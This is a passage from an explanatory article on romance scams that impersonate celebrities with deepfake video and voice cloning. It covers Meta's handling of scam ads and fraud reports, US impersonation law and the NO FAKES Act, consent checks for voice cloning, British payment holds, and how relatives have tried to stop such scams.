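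Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents "present a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it had counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He said the higher prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that scam reports fell and revenue dipped slightly after Meta tested them. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. His reply weakens the $16 billion figure but doesn't resolve the underlying complaint, because Meta could publish a more accurate number and has not done so.

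An impostor is more likely to reach a lonely fan through a message, which is free to send, than through an ad. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Staff hoped to reduce that to 75%.

Horwitz found a case that shows how people can lose money when Meta is slow to remove a scam account. A hacker took over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. The recruiter estimated that her friends and colleagues sent Meta more than 100 reports. After about a month, one of them, a former army officer, told her that he had lost C$40,000. At least four other military colleagues lost money before Meta took the account down. The police traced some of the money to bank accounts in Nigeria but couldn't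 recover it.

### The law on pretending to be someone

Lying to a fan to get her money is already a crime. In the United States, wire fraud carries up to 20 years in federal prison, whether or not the scammer uses AI. New impersonation laws therefore matter less for punishing scammers than for applying to the companies whose services they use.

The FTC's Impersonation Rule, completed in 2024, lets the agency sue people who pose as a government body or a business, recover victims' money and seek civil penalties. The agency reports bringing a dozen cases and securing more than $70 million for consumers (FTC, 2026). Reported losses to all impostors were $3.5 billion in 2025 alone. The cases it names concern sellers of health insurance, debt relief, tax services and similar products, who are far easier to sue in an American court than a scammer in Lagos.

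In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals. It also asked whether the rule should cover companies that supply a tool when they have reason to know that customers will use it to impersonate people. The FTC's 2026 description of the rule still mentions only governments and businesses, so someone who pretends to be Steve Burton appears to fall outside it, though the rule might cover a scammer who invents a management company for him. From 15 to 26 June 2026, while the stories about fake Hollywood stars were circulating, the agency ran a campaign with Google, Microsoft and others that also focused on impostors who pose as governments and businesses.

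The NO FAKES Act, a bill that senators from both parties reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone a federal right over realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance. It would let them sue people who make or share such copies without permission, along with companies whose products mainly serve that purpose. Platforms would have to remove a copy after notice. An earlier version expired with the previous Congress, and this one will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Tennessee has had a narrower law, the ELVIS Act, since 2024.

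Such a right would belong to the person shown in the video, so Burton could sue over the clip that greeted Abigail by name, but Abigail could not. It also wouldn't cover a stolen photograph, and the scammer who posed as James Spader to Linda C. may have used nothing more.

Voice-cloning companies are under pressure to check that speakers consent to being cloned. In March 2025 the American testing organisation Consumer Reports examined six cloning products and found that four had no technical means of checking that the speaker had agreed. A company could ask the speaker to read out a new sentence before it makes the clone, which no scammer could get Burton to do. The check would probably stop careless criminals, but others could run free software on their own computers, where no company can ask for the sentence.

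### Delays, relatives and warnings

Stars mostly rely on warnings. Burton has said that he never asks for money, and his wife has said that he isn't messaging anyone privately. Such warnings are free and easy to remember, but nobody seems to have measured whether they work. A fan who already believes she is the exception may think a public denial is meant to protect their secret. Public figures in Britain and the EU can also use Meta's face matching, but they have to opt in. Someone suggested that Bigham take himself off the internet, but he refused, and few actors could realistically do so.

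The evidence for making companies act is better. There is an independent estimate of the effect of Britain's refund rule, though a weak one for long romance scams. For platforms, the closest thing to an experiment happened unintentionally at Meta. Horwitz and Engen Tham reported in December 2025 that scams and other banned content had made up about 19% of Meta's advertising revenue from China. A special team cut that to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not ordered its closure. There was no control group, and the figures include gambling and pornography as well as scams. But the fall while the team was working and the rise after it was disbanded are reasonable evidence that enforcement worked.

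There is a good argument for payment delays, but less data on whether they work. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The refund rule began in the same month, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two measures.

Delaying a payment helps only if someone uses the time to check it. If Carol's bank had held her $140,000 wire for three days and only asked her to confirm it, she would have done so, perhaps with the "star" telling her what to say. If someone had phoned her sister during those three days, or asked Carol to get the man on a call with the fraud team, the delay might have saved most of what she lost. For Abigail, a delay in the hurried sale of her home would have been more useful.

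The evidence on whether relatives can stop these scams is anecdotal and mixed. Vivian Ruvalcaba stopped a $70,000 payment. Jean Booth's friends and family warned her for months, but she paid anyway, and the Tennessee woman's family has been unable to stop the scam involving a fake Sam Heughan. The coverage probably over-represents failures, because a scam that a family ends in its first week is unlikely to make the news.

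Vivian kept the $70,000 where it was, even though her mother still believed in the video. A relative who can't change a victim's mind may still be able to reach the bank in time, and some legal authority over the account helps more with that than a better explanation of deepfakes.
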